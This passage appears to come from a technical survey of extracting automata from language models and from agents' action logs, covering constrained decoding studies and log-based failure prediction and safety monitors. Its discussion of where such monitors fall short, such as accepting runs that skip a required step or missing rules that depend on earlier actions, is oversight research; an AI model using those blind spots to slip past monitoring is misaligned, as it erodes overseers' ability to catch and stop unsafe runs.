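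Cutting off improbable tokens reduces the number of transitions further. One way is to keep only the k most likely tokens. Another is top-p, a common rule that keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

### GPT-2 with a guiding automaton

In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (2024), Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues extracted PDFAs from the product of GPT-2 and a guiding automaton. Like a language model, the product gives a next-symbol distribution after each prefix. It takes GPT-2's distribution, sets the probability of every symbol the guide forbids to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the guide allows only 5 and 7, and GPT-2 gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06, the product gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

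The zeros cause a problem for the learner because GPT-2 returns a distribution after any string, including strings that the guide rules out, such as "0..5" when the output has to be a number. If the learner compared prefixes on such continuations, it could put two prefixes in different states because of text that the product can never generate.

Carrasco and colleagues therefore define an equivalence that ignores impossible continuations. Two possible prefixes are equivalent if their distributions match after every continuation that can occur. To match, two distributions must have each symbol's probabilities in the same box, and the same symbols must be possible in both. They describe this second condition in their later paper on matching rules. Without it, a symbol's probabilities of 0 and 0.2 could share a box, even though the symbol can occur in only one of the distributions. The condition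 also ensures that equivalent prefixes have the same possible continuations, so the learner never has to compare a continuation that can follow only one of them.

Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, adapts the tree-based learner from *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023). Omit-Zero leaves out transitions with zero probability, so if the guide allows ten symbols at a state, the learner follows ten transitions instead of 50,257. On randomly generated PDFAs, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard version of the earlier learner and about 3 times as fast as a version whose teacher already filtered out impossible strings.

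### Professions and numbers

In the first case study, Carrasco and colleagues looked for gender bias by comparing the professions to which GPT-2 gives the highest probability after "man" and after "woman". When the guide allows only a few sentences, a reader can take the probabilities directly from the PDFA's states. But when they changed a tokenizer setting, the most likely professions changed too.

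Tokenizer settings can matter this much because they determine which tokens the learner queries. GPT-2, for example, has different tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and can assign them very different probabilities. The extracted PDFA may be correct for each setting, but a claim such as "GPT-2 associates women with this profession" needs to hold for both.

In the second case study, GPT-2 had to write a number between 0 and 1 as "0." followed by digits. Carrasco and colleagues extracted one PDFA over the ten digits and another over 994 numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. They then compared numbers drawn from each PDFA with numbers drawn from GPT-2. In one type of test, they divided the range into bins and checked whether both sets of numbers were spread over them in the same way.

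The PDFA over ten digits matched GPT-2 on every reported test. The PDFA over 994 tokens passed the test with 10 bins but failed those with finer bins. With ten equal bins, a value's bin depends only on its first digit after the decimal point, so 0.31 and 0.38 fall in the same bin. The 994-token PDFA therefore got the first digits about right but not the later ones.

This suggests that a larger alphabet makes the extracted automaton less accurate, for two plausible reasons. The learner has 99 times as many transitions to explore from each state. The average probability of a symbol also falls from about 0.1 to 0.001, so boxes of a given width hide more of the differences between states.

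However, the two extractions differed in more than alphabet size. The time limit was 30 seconds for the ten digits and 300 seconds for the 994 tokens, so the learner had about a tenth as much time per symbol in the larger case. The target distributions of numbers also differed. With all numeric tokens allowed, GPT-2 can write the "25" in 0.25 as a single token, but with only single digits it has to generate 2 and then 5, which can have a different probability. Isolating the effect of alphabet size would require at least running both extractions until they finished.

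### Recovering the guide

Three of these researchers later turned to larger models. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) treat prompts, guides and cut-offs as operations that can be combined, and show that combining them can have unexpected effects.

In one example, they again asked GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1. At each step, they kept the 200 most likely tokens and then removed those that didn't fit the format. Any digit could follow "0.", but after 0.0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, the 200 tokens included neither a digit nor the end marker. Generation got stuck this way with a probability of about 43%. GPT-2 could complete only the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. When it always chose the most likely remaining token, it produced 0.5.

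The main experiments used four Qwen3 models, which have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The models were prompted for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. The guide had nine states and an alphabet of 13 symbols: the ten digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and the letter e. It accepted numbers of any size, in ordinary or scientific notation.

Without a cut-off, the extracted DFAs had seven or eight states and passed a sampling test with ε and δ set to 0.001. An exact comparison then showed that all of them wrongly accepted strings that are not numbers. Iturbide and colleagues repeated the extraction for one of the 4-billion-parameter models with ε and δ set to 0.0001, and after about seven minutes obtained a nine-state DFA that was exactly right.

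But that DFA accepts the same strings as the guide. Without a cut-off, no token has a probability of zero, so the model can produce every string the guide allows, whatever the prompt asks for. The extraction therefore returned an automaton that the researchers had written, and it contains no information about how the model responds to the prompt.

Stricter cut-offs show more of the model's own choices, but they made extraction harder. When only the 20 or 200 most likely tokens were kept, every run stopped because its automaton grew past nine states. Iturbide and colleagues set this limit because they were testing whether the automaton still matched the guide, and one with more than nine states could not.

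The result was worse with the settings recommended for Qwen3 (top-p of 0.8, only the 20 most likely tokens, and a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens). For one of the 30-billion-parameter models, the learner proposed a DFA that rejects everything, and the sampling test accepted it. The model could produce a few strings, fewer than 100, but the test almost never hit one because it drew half its strings at random and half from the guide's language. Sampling from the model itself, as Bhattamishra and colleagues do, would have found the model's strings immediately.

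Iturbide and colleagues also tried to learn the beginnings of numbers instead of complete numbers. The same model wrote 6.28e-1 in all 3,000 runs. A DFA that accepts exactly the beginnings of this string needs nine states, but the extracted DFA had only four and still passed the test. With so few states, it can represent how the model's answer starts but not the rest.

### Large models with two output symbols

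Bhattamishra and colleagues gave the models more freedom. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads bytes. The prompt described a simple language, listed several example strings and asked for another. Besides a newline to end the string, the models could write only two symbols, either 0 and 1 or an opening and a closing bracket.

For each language, Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 100 strings with top-p at 0.9, extracted a DFA, and tested it on 1,000 new strings. A test string counted as correct only if the DFA agreed with the model at every prefix. As a baseline, they measured how well the DFA of the requested language predicted the model's behaviour:

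| Requested strings | States needed | States extracted, 1B | States extracted, 7B | Accuracy, 1B | Accuracy, 7B | Baseline, 1B | Baseline, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| No 000 | 4 | 7 | 35 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 128 | 99.8% | 96.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0% | 2.7% |
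| Balanced brackets to depth 4 | 6 | 53 | 99 | 94.0% | 97.8% | 22.9% | 73.3% |

These results are better evidence that extraction can reveal something about a large model. The limit on output symbols corresponds to a guide with a single state, so it can't account for automata with dozens of states. The requested language can't account for them either, since it mostly predicts the models' behaviour badly. However, a baseline of 0% can exaggerate the difference, because the measure checks every prefix and a single disagreement near the start can make every test string count as wrong. When the 1B model had to repeat 10, for example, its DFA differed from the requested language on only two strings.

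The automata also helped to find errors, as they had for the small transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues listed up to the first 500 strings on which each DFA disagreed with the requested language, then checked them on the model. Between 83% and nearly 100% were real errors. The rates were lowest for brackets, where many of the listed strings were longer than the training strings, most of which had fewer than 20 symbols.

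Comparing the two models' DFAs also showed that the models made different types of mistakes. The 1B model allowed invalid strings, such as those with one or two unclosed brackets or nesting deeper than 4. The 7B model was more accurate but sometimes ruled out valid strings. For example, it would not produce 00000 when asked for 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, although any of the four groups may be empty.

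Narrowing the task made querying feasible, but the resulting DFAs were too large to read. Bhattamishra and colleagues instead found these patterns by looking at lists of strings on which the DFAs differed. For strings with an odd number of 1s, they couldn't find a pattern.

Extraction failed on a slightly harder task. With two types of brackets instead of one, the share of the 7B model's strings that were correct fell from over 90% to under 30%. The algorithm found more than 1,000 states without reaching a DFA that fitted the 100 training strings. An intermediate DFA with about 384 states was about 64% accurate. The alphabet still had only four symbols, and the requested language needs only 32 states, so the difficulty came from the model's irregular behaviour.

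### Asking the model about a task

A language model can also act as the teacher for a task described in words. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) used the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B to learn the rules for a robot on an 8×8 grid. The robot has to avoid lava and reach a charging tile, and if it gets wet, it has to dry off before charging. The alphabet has four colours, one for each type of tile.

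For a membership query, Mixtral receives the rules and a sequence of colours, reasons about whether the sequence follows the rules, and ends with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A guide enforces this format. The best version of the learner looks for two small DFAs that fit all the answers so far, chooses a sequence on which they disagree, and queries Mixtral on it. The learner ignores any "unsure" answer and queries another sequence.

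Allowing Mixtral to answer "unsure" clearly improved the results, because without that option it often guessed after writing in its reasoning that it didn't know. The improvement was especially large with L*, even though L* had to treat "unsure" as "no". The learner also used two demonstrations of the robot's route, and it took 5 to 15 rounds of analysing them to find a good DFA, even when the prompt contained all the rules.

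The resulting DFA describes the robot's task, based on Mixtral's answers and corrected by the demonstrations. It doesn't describe how Mixtral would control the robot or what text it tends to write. It also isn't an exact record of Mixtral's yes/no judgements. Each query's prompt includes the earlier questions and answers, so the same question could get a different answer at another point in the process.

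The two approaches also treat mistakes differently. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by 3, repeating each question 30 times. For several numbers, most of the answers were wrong, so a majority vote would make the wrong answer more consistent instead of correcting it. Their algorithm can handle such errors, but only with a separate source of reliable counterexamples, such as a simulator. An automaton meant to capture GPT-4o-mini's own behaviour should instead reproduce its wrong answers.

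### When a limited result is enough

Limiting the model to a narrow task avoids the obstacles of a large vocabulary and a long context because the automaton no longer has to describe most of the model's behaviour. If an application inserts a message of 20 GPT-2 tokens into its prompt, there are about 10^94 possible prompts. Each may need its own automaton, since an automaton extracted for one prompt is not guaranteed to be accurate for any other.

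A guide can also hide what the model would do without it. Iturbide and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models tend to give a long explanation before the number they were asked for. A guide that allows only numbers forces such a model to start with the number, and the scaled-up probabilities don't show how unlikely that start would have been without the guide.

Still, a result that holds only for the limited model can be enough for some uses. If a program always sends the same prompt and enforces the same guide and cut-off, its users only encounter the limited model, so the model's behaviour under other conditions doesn't matter for that purpose.

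For a narrow task, listing the possible outputs can be informative. With the recommended settings, Iturbide and colleagues explored everything that Qwen3-4B could write up to a length of four when asked for a number between −1 and 1. It never produced a negative number. When they asked for a positive integer, the output contained a decimal point with a probability of about 22%. Anyone using the model to generate test data would need to know this, and they could find it out without a theory of the whole model.

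*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies a similar approach to ordinary text. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has k tokens. It then checks properties of the resulting tree, such as whether biased text also has a certain sentiment. With k = 5, ten steps give at most about 10 million texts. With α = 0.9, however, the tree may cover as little as 35% of the original model's probability after ten steps, or less if the limit of k removes more tokens.

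The result is therefore reliable only if the application enforces the same limits as the analysis. A small change in top-p, from 0.9 to 0.95, increased the number of erroneous strings from two to more than 500 in the DFA that Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted from the 1B model for repetitions of 10.

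## What do automata built from agents' action logs show?

Automata built from action logs show which actions tend to follow which when an agent works on a task. An agent is a program in which a language model completes a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search function or code editor and reading the results. The automata are small and quick to build, and they can help people spot runs that are going wrong. But they describe the agent's tools and tasks at least as much as the model, and they reveal little about why the model chose an action.

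### From tokens to actions

Each symbol in these automata stands for a whole action, such as "search", "edit" or "run", however many tokens the model wrote to perform it. The automata are built from recordings of past runs, without querying the model.

Building an automaton from an agent's action log avoids both the large vocabulary and the long context. An automaton with 42 actions and 43 states has at most 1,806 transitions, while one with 100 states over GPT-2's vocabulary can have 5 million. A run of many thousands of tokens becomes a string of a few dozen or a few hundred symbols.

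Logs are limited because they contain only what the agent did. A researcher can test what a constrained model would do after any allowed prefix, but a log has no data on prefixes that never occurred. It also contains no examples of impossible runs, so even an automaton that accepts every sequence would fit it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not, in general, enough to identify the right language. The resulting automaton therefore depends on how far the method generalises from the log.

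### One state per action

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a very simple rule, under which the state is the last action. They build the automaton in four steps:

1. Turn each message in the log into a symbol. If the message calls a tool, the tool's name is the symbol. Otherwise, the program looks for an action tag or a command, and if it finds neither, it uses the sender's role and the type of content, such as "user, text".
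2. Put all runs into a prefix tree, where runs share a path for as long as they consist of the same actions.
3. Merge all nodes of the tree that the same action leads to.
4. Delete each transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way to continue from its state.

For example, the run "user, search, edit, search, run" gives a tree with six nodes, one for the start and one for each step. Merging the two search nodes leaves five states and creates a loop between search and edit. The automaton now also accepts runs that repeat this loop and the run "user, search, run", which skips the editing.

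Every node except the start has exactly one incoming action, so the merged automaton always has one state per action plus a start state. Its size therefore doesn't measure how complex the agent's behaviour is, and an agent that chose its tools at random would get the same number of states as a skilled one.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public data sets with 6 to 42 actions and got automata with 7 to 43 states. The table shows ten of the twelve. AUROC measures failure prediction, which is discussed below. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

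| Data set | Agent's work | Runs | Actions | States | States, Alergia | States, RPNI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey | Phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 | not used |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 | 0.703 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 899 | 0.894 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 6,506 | 0.864 |
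| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 25 | 14,249 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 | 0.799 |
| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 149 | 382 | 0.903 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 45 | 62,495 | 0.890 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 31 | 38,232 | 0.774 |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 | 0.941 |

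RPNI, a classic algorithm from 1992, also starts from a prefix tree, but it relies on rejected strings to decide which nodes to merge. The logs contain none, so it merged very little, and on most data sets it hit the 120-second limit. Its huge automata are mostly unmerged prefix trees, so they are a weak baseline. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it needs only accepted strings. It merges two nodes when the frequencies of what follows them are statistically compatible, and it produced between one and six times as many states.

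The small automata generalise well to new runs. Their replay fitness, the average share of a run's actions that the automaton can follow, was at least 0.997 on held-out runs from every data set. They also rejected all random sequences of actions and at least 99.9% of real runs whose actions Cho and colleagues had shuffled.

The shuffling test is easy to pass on the SWE-agent logs because about half of all messages have the role "user", and the automaton never allows two of them in a row. Nearly every shuffle puts two of them together, so this rule alone rejects it. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The telecom automaton still accepted 39% of the runs after a single action was deleted, so someone using it to check whether a customer-service agent had skipped a required step could easily miss the omission.

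### What the automaton forgets

Suppose a coding agent must run the tests after its last edit and before submitting its work. The sequence "edit, run, search, submit" follows this rule, while "edit, search, submit" breaks it. Either way, the automaton is in the state "search" just before the agent submits. If the logs contain the first sequence and, elsewhere, a search directly after an edit, the automaton also accepts the second sequence. It can't express any rule that depends on actions before the last one.

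The method merges prefixes that end in the same action without checking whether they are distinguishable, so the result is essentially a bigram model, the n-gram model that uses only the previous symbol. On all twelve data sets, the automaton's predictions matched a bigram model's to within 0.0009 bits. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the construction as a classical one from process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from event logs.

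Their main defence is that the last action carries most of the information. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next action is 2.16 bits with no knowledge of the run so far, 1.06 given the last action, 0.80 given the last two, and 0.79 given the last three. They also found that features based on the last two actions made failure prediction slightly worse, lowering the average AUROC by 0.021.

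This supports using short histories to predict actions on average, but it doesn't rule out important exceptions. Comparing histories of one, two and three actions would not reveal a dependency on something that happened 50 steps earlier. A bigram model can also predict most steps well and still miss a rule that matters for safety.

Other researchers test whether one step of memory is enough before they use the automaton. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, group similar steps by clustering and fit a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Two final states stand for success and failure. The chain then has to pass two tests:

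- **Memory.** They fit a second chain that also uses the previous state, and compute 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁). Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free parameters in the two chains, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the log. If the result is negative, the better fit outweighs the penalty for extra parameters, and the simpler chain fails.
- **Timing.** They compare how many steps successful runs take in the chain and in the log.

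The memory test was essential. On 15 artificial logs in which the next state depended on the last two states, it rejected every chain, while the timing test rejected none. On 30 logs from true one-step chains, both tests accepted every chain.

The SWE-agent automaton would probably fail the memory test. Knowing the second-to-last action saves about 0.26 bits per step, and the log has tens of thousands of steps. Only about 50 pairs of consecutive actions are common enough to remain in the automaton, so the penalty for extra parameters would be much smaller than the total saving. Tran-Truong and Le have so far validated their method only on artificial logs, and they stress that this does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

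### Who chooses the labels?

The labels lose even more information than the merging does. An action labeled "edit" can fix a bug or introduce one, and the automaton treats both the same way. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues sorted 175 different commands into seven categories. This grouping would be exact only if swapping one command for another in the same category never changed what followed, which is clearly untrue of edits.

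Fixed rules can also create meaningless symbols. Cho and colleagues built one SWE-agent automaton from successful runs, which had 9 states, and another from failed runs, which had 25. All 16 additional states came from rare ways the program had parsed tool output, with labels such as "user:versioneer", so they don't show that failing agents explore more widely. Failed runs also made up 84% of the data, which gave rare labels more chances to appear in them.

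In reply to the concern about labels, Cho and colleagues tried coarser and finer ones and found a replay fitness of at least 0.999 at every level. However, coarser labels make replay easier, and the coarsest version for SWE-agent had only two symbols. Their results on failure prediction are more informative. The standard labels did at least as well as the coarsest ones on 10 of 12 data sets, and clearly better where the coarsest labels left three symbols or fewer. Some detail is therefore necessary, but these results don't show which details are safe to drop.

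Another option is to let a language model choose the labels. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, do this for an agent that tests the security of computers, in three stages:

1. The language model reads batches of steps from all runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results it receives.
2. It merges categories with similar meanings into one list.
3. It reads each run again and assigns every step a pair of categories from the list. In a coding task, such a pair could be "run tests" and "found an error".

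Alergia then learns a Markov chain from the labelled runs. Unlike merging by last action, it can keep two states with the same label separate if different things tend to happen after them. In the coding example, the chain could have one "search" state for runs with a recent test and another for runs without one, if the logs contain enough examples of both.

Twenty runs per scenario may not provide enough data. Each run had at most 20 turns, so a scenario provided at most about 400 steps. One of the chains had 57 states, which leaves an average of at most about seven steps per state, too few to estimate most transition probabilities well. With so little data, Alergia can also fail to detect that two states differ and merge them.

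The labels may be wrong. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have the model try again when its answer doesn't follow the required format, but a wrong label in the right format still enters the automaton. Using two names for the same action creates unnecessary states, while using one name for two different actions may hide the difference between them. DeepSeek V4 Flash both carried out the runs and labelled them, so it could have misread a result in the same way both times.

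### Passing a strategy to a smaller model

To test whether the chains contain useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide two smaller models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted 12 scenarios five times with each type of help:

| Help from the chain | Successes, 14B | Successes, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Most common steps to success | 7 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
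| Short strategy written by a larger model | 7 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Detailed strategy written by a larger model | 13 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| One suggestion at a time | 23 of 60 | 17 of 60 |

In the last and most successful version, a program follows the run in the Markov chain and suggests only the next action. After each step, the small model labels what happened, and the program moves to the matching state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say this version works better because small models tend to lose track of where they are in a longer plan.

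The increase from 1 to 23 successes is too large to be chance, but not all of it is evidence for the automaton. The system also stores frequent concrete commands for each category, which restores some of the content that the labels remove. The version with single suggestions also detects dead ends and prevents repetition. A comparison with a small model given only the log of a successful run would help isolate what the chain contributes. The chains also came from the scenarios the small models then attempted, so the experiment doesn't test whether the strategies work on new tasks.

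People may find the full chains hard to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success, and another from 41 to 7 by dropping unlikely transitions and merging loops. The second reduction put a step that mattered for success inside a merged group of states. They plan user studies to test whether such diagrams help people understand an agent.

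### The model or its tools?

If an automaton explains a model, it should change when a different model performs the same tasks. The tau2-bench logs allow a test of this because they contain runs by four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on identical tasks. Cho and colleagues built one automaton per task suite from all four models' runs, and each automaton replayed every model's runs on that suite with a fitness of 1.000.

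This result is unsurprising, because the automaton was built from runs by every model, and merging keeps all their transitions except those that occurred only once. A stricter test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. The average fitness was still 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom.

The automata are so similar partly because the software around the model determines many of the transitions. In the retail logs, a tool's reply always follows a request for order details. In the airline logs, the customer has to answer a message from the agent before the agent can call another tool. Any model connected to this software would produce these transitions. The states are also nearly the same because they are the available actions.

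Cho and colleagues draw the same conclusion and regard it as an advantage. If the structure depends mainly on the tools, prompts and tasks, a company can replace its model and keep the same monitor. But this is a serious limitation for someone who wants to understand the model, because four different models look almost alike.

The models differ in how often they take each transition. A failure predictor trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.877, which fell to 0.786 when it was tested on another model. For some pairs of models, it was little better than guessing, with a minimum AUROC of 0.54. Comparing models therefore requires the transition probabilities as well as the diagram. Even then, the automaton shows what a model tends to do with these tools, and it could behave differently with others.

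### Predicting failure

Replay fitness, which measures how well a run fits the automaton, predicted success about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.5), since failed runs also follow allowed transitions. Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on more detailed features, including how often a run visits each state, how surprising its transitions are, how long its messages are, and how many errors occur in each state. On held-out runs, AUROC ranged from 0.703 for SWE-smith to 0.941 for telecom.

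These predictions are useful, but the automaton contributes less to them than it appears to. With a simpler classifier on SWE-agent, features computed from the action sequence alone had an AUROC of 0.793, and features based on states had 0.813. On SWE-smith, the figures were 0.703 and 0.718. The state features also included message lengths and error rates, which the sequence features left out, so even this small gain may not come from the automaton. Each state is just the last action, so the error rate in the state "edit" is the error rate of edits, which can be calculated without an automaton.

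Cho and colleagues got worse predictions on 8 of 9 data sets when they computed the same kind of features from Alergia's more elaborate automata instead of using the last action as the state. With more states, each state has fewer examples, so the estimates become less reliable.

The automaton can also help another model predict an agent's next action. Without any information from past runs, GPT-4.1-mini correctly predicted 27.6% of the next actions in the retail logs. A description of the whole automaton raised this to 52.2%. A short list of the actions that usually follow the current one helped more, raising it to 65.1%.

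### Monitoring an agent while it works

A monitor has to raise an alarm before the run ends. On SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues tested one that flags repetitive runs with few different states. It raised its alarm after 32% of the run on average and caught 95.5% of the failures. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, but so did 84.3% of all runs, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and would have caught every failure. Flagging everything also had a slightly higher F1, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, at 0.914 compared with 0.904 for the monitor.

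A stricter threshold is more useful. It caught only 11.3% of the failures but raised no false alarms, which could justify automatically stopping the runs it flags. But the test set contained only about 60 successful runs, so a false-alarm rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed.

For safety, it may be better to define states by the conditions that matter than by actions. Wang and Wei (2025) have experts write yes/no conditions in *ProbGuard* and use each combination of answers as a state. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The third condition records exactly the part of the past that the safety rule depends on.

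The monitor learns a Markov chain over these states from 30 runs per task. While the agent works, it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Wang and Wei tested it in simulated household tasks, with a threshold of 0.9:

| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 14.07% | 47.74% |
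| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the agent prevented about two thirds of unsafe runs and preserved four fifths of completed tasks. This is the strongest evidence that an automaton built from logs can make an agent safer, because the experiment measured what happened after the monitor intervened.

It isn't a guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task, far more than the 30 they used. The calculation also assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant about the past. If the experts leave out an important condition, more runs will make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

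Cho and colleagues compared the two approaches on five data sets and found an average AUROC of 0.817 for their own features and 0.641 for ProbGuard. But they had no conditions from experts for these tasks, so they gave ProbGuard one state per action. This removed ProbGuard's main strength, so the comparison mostly shows that such a monitor depends on well-chosen states.
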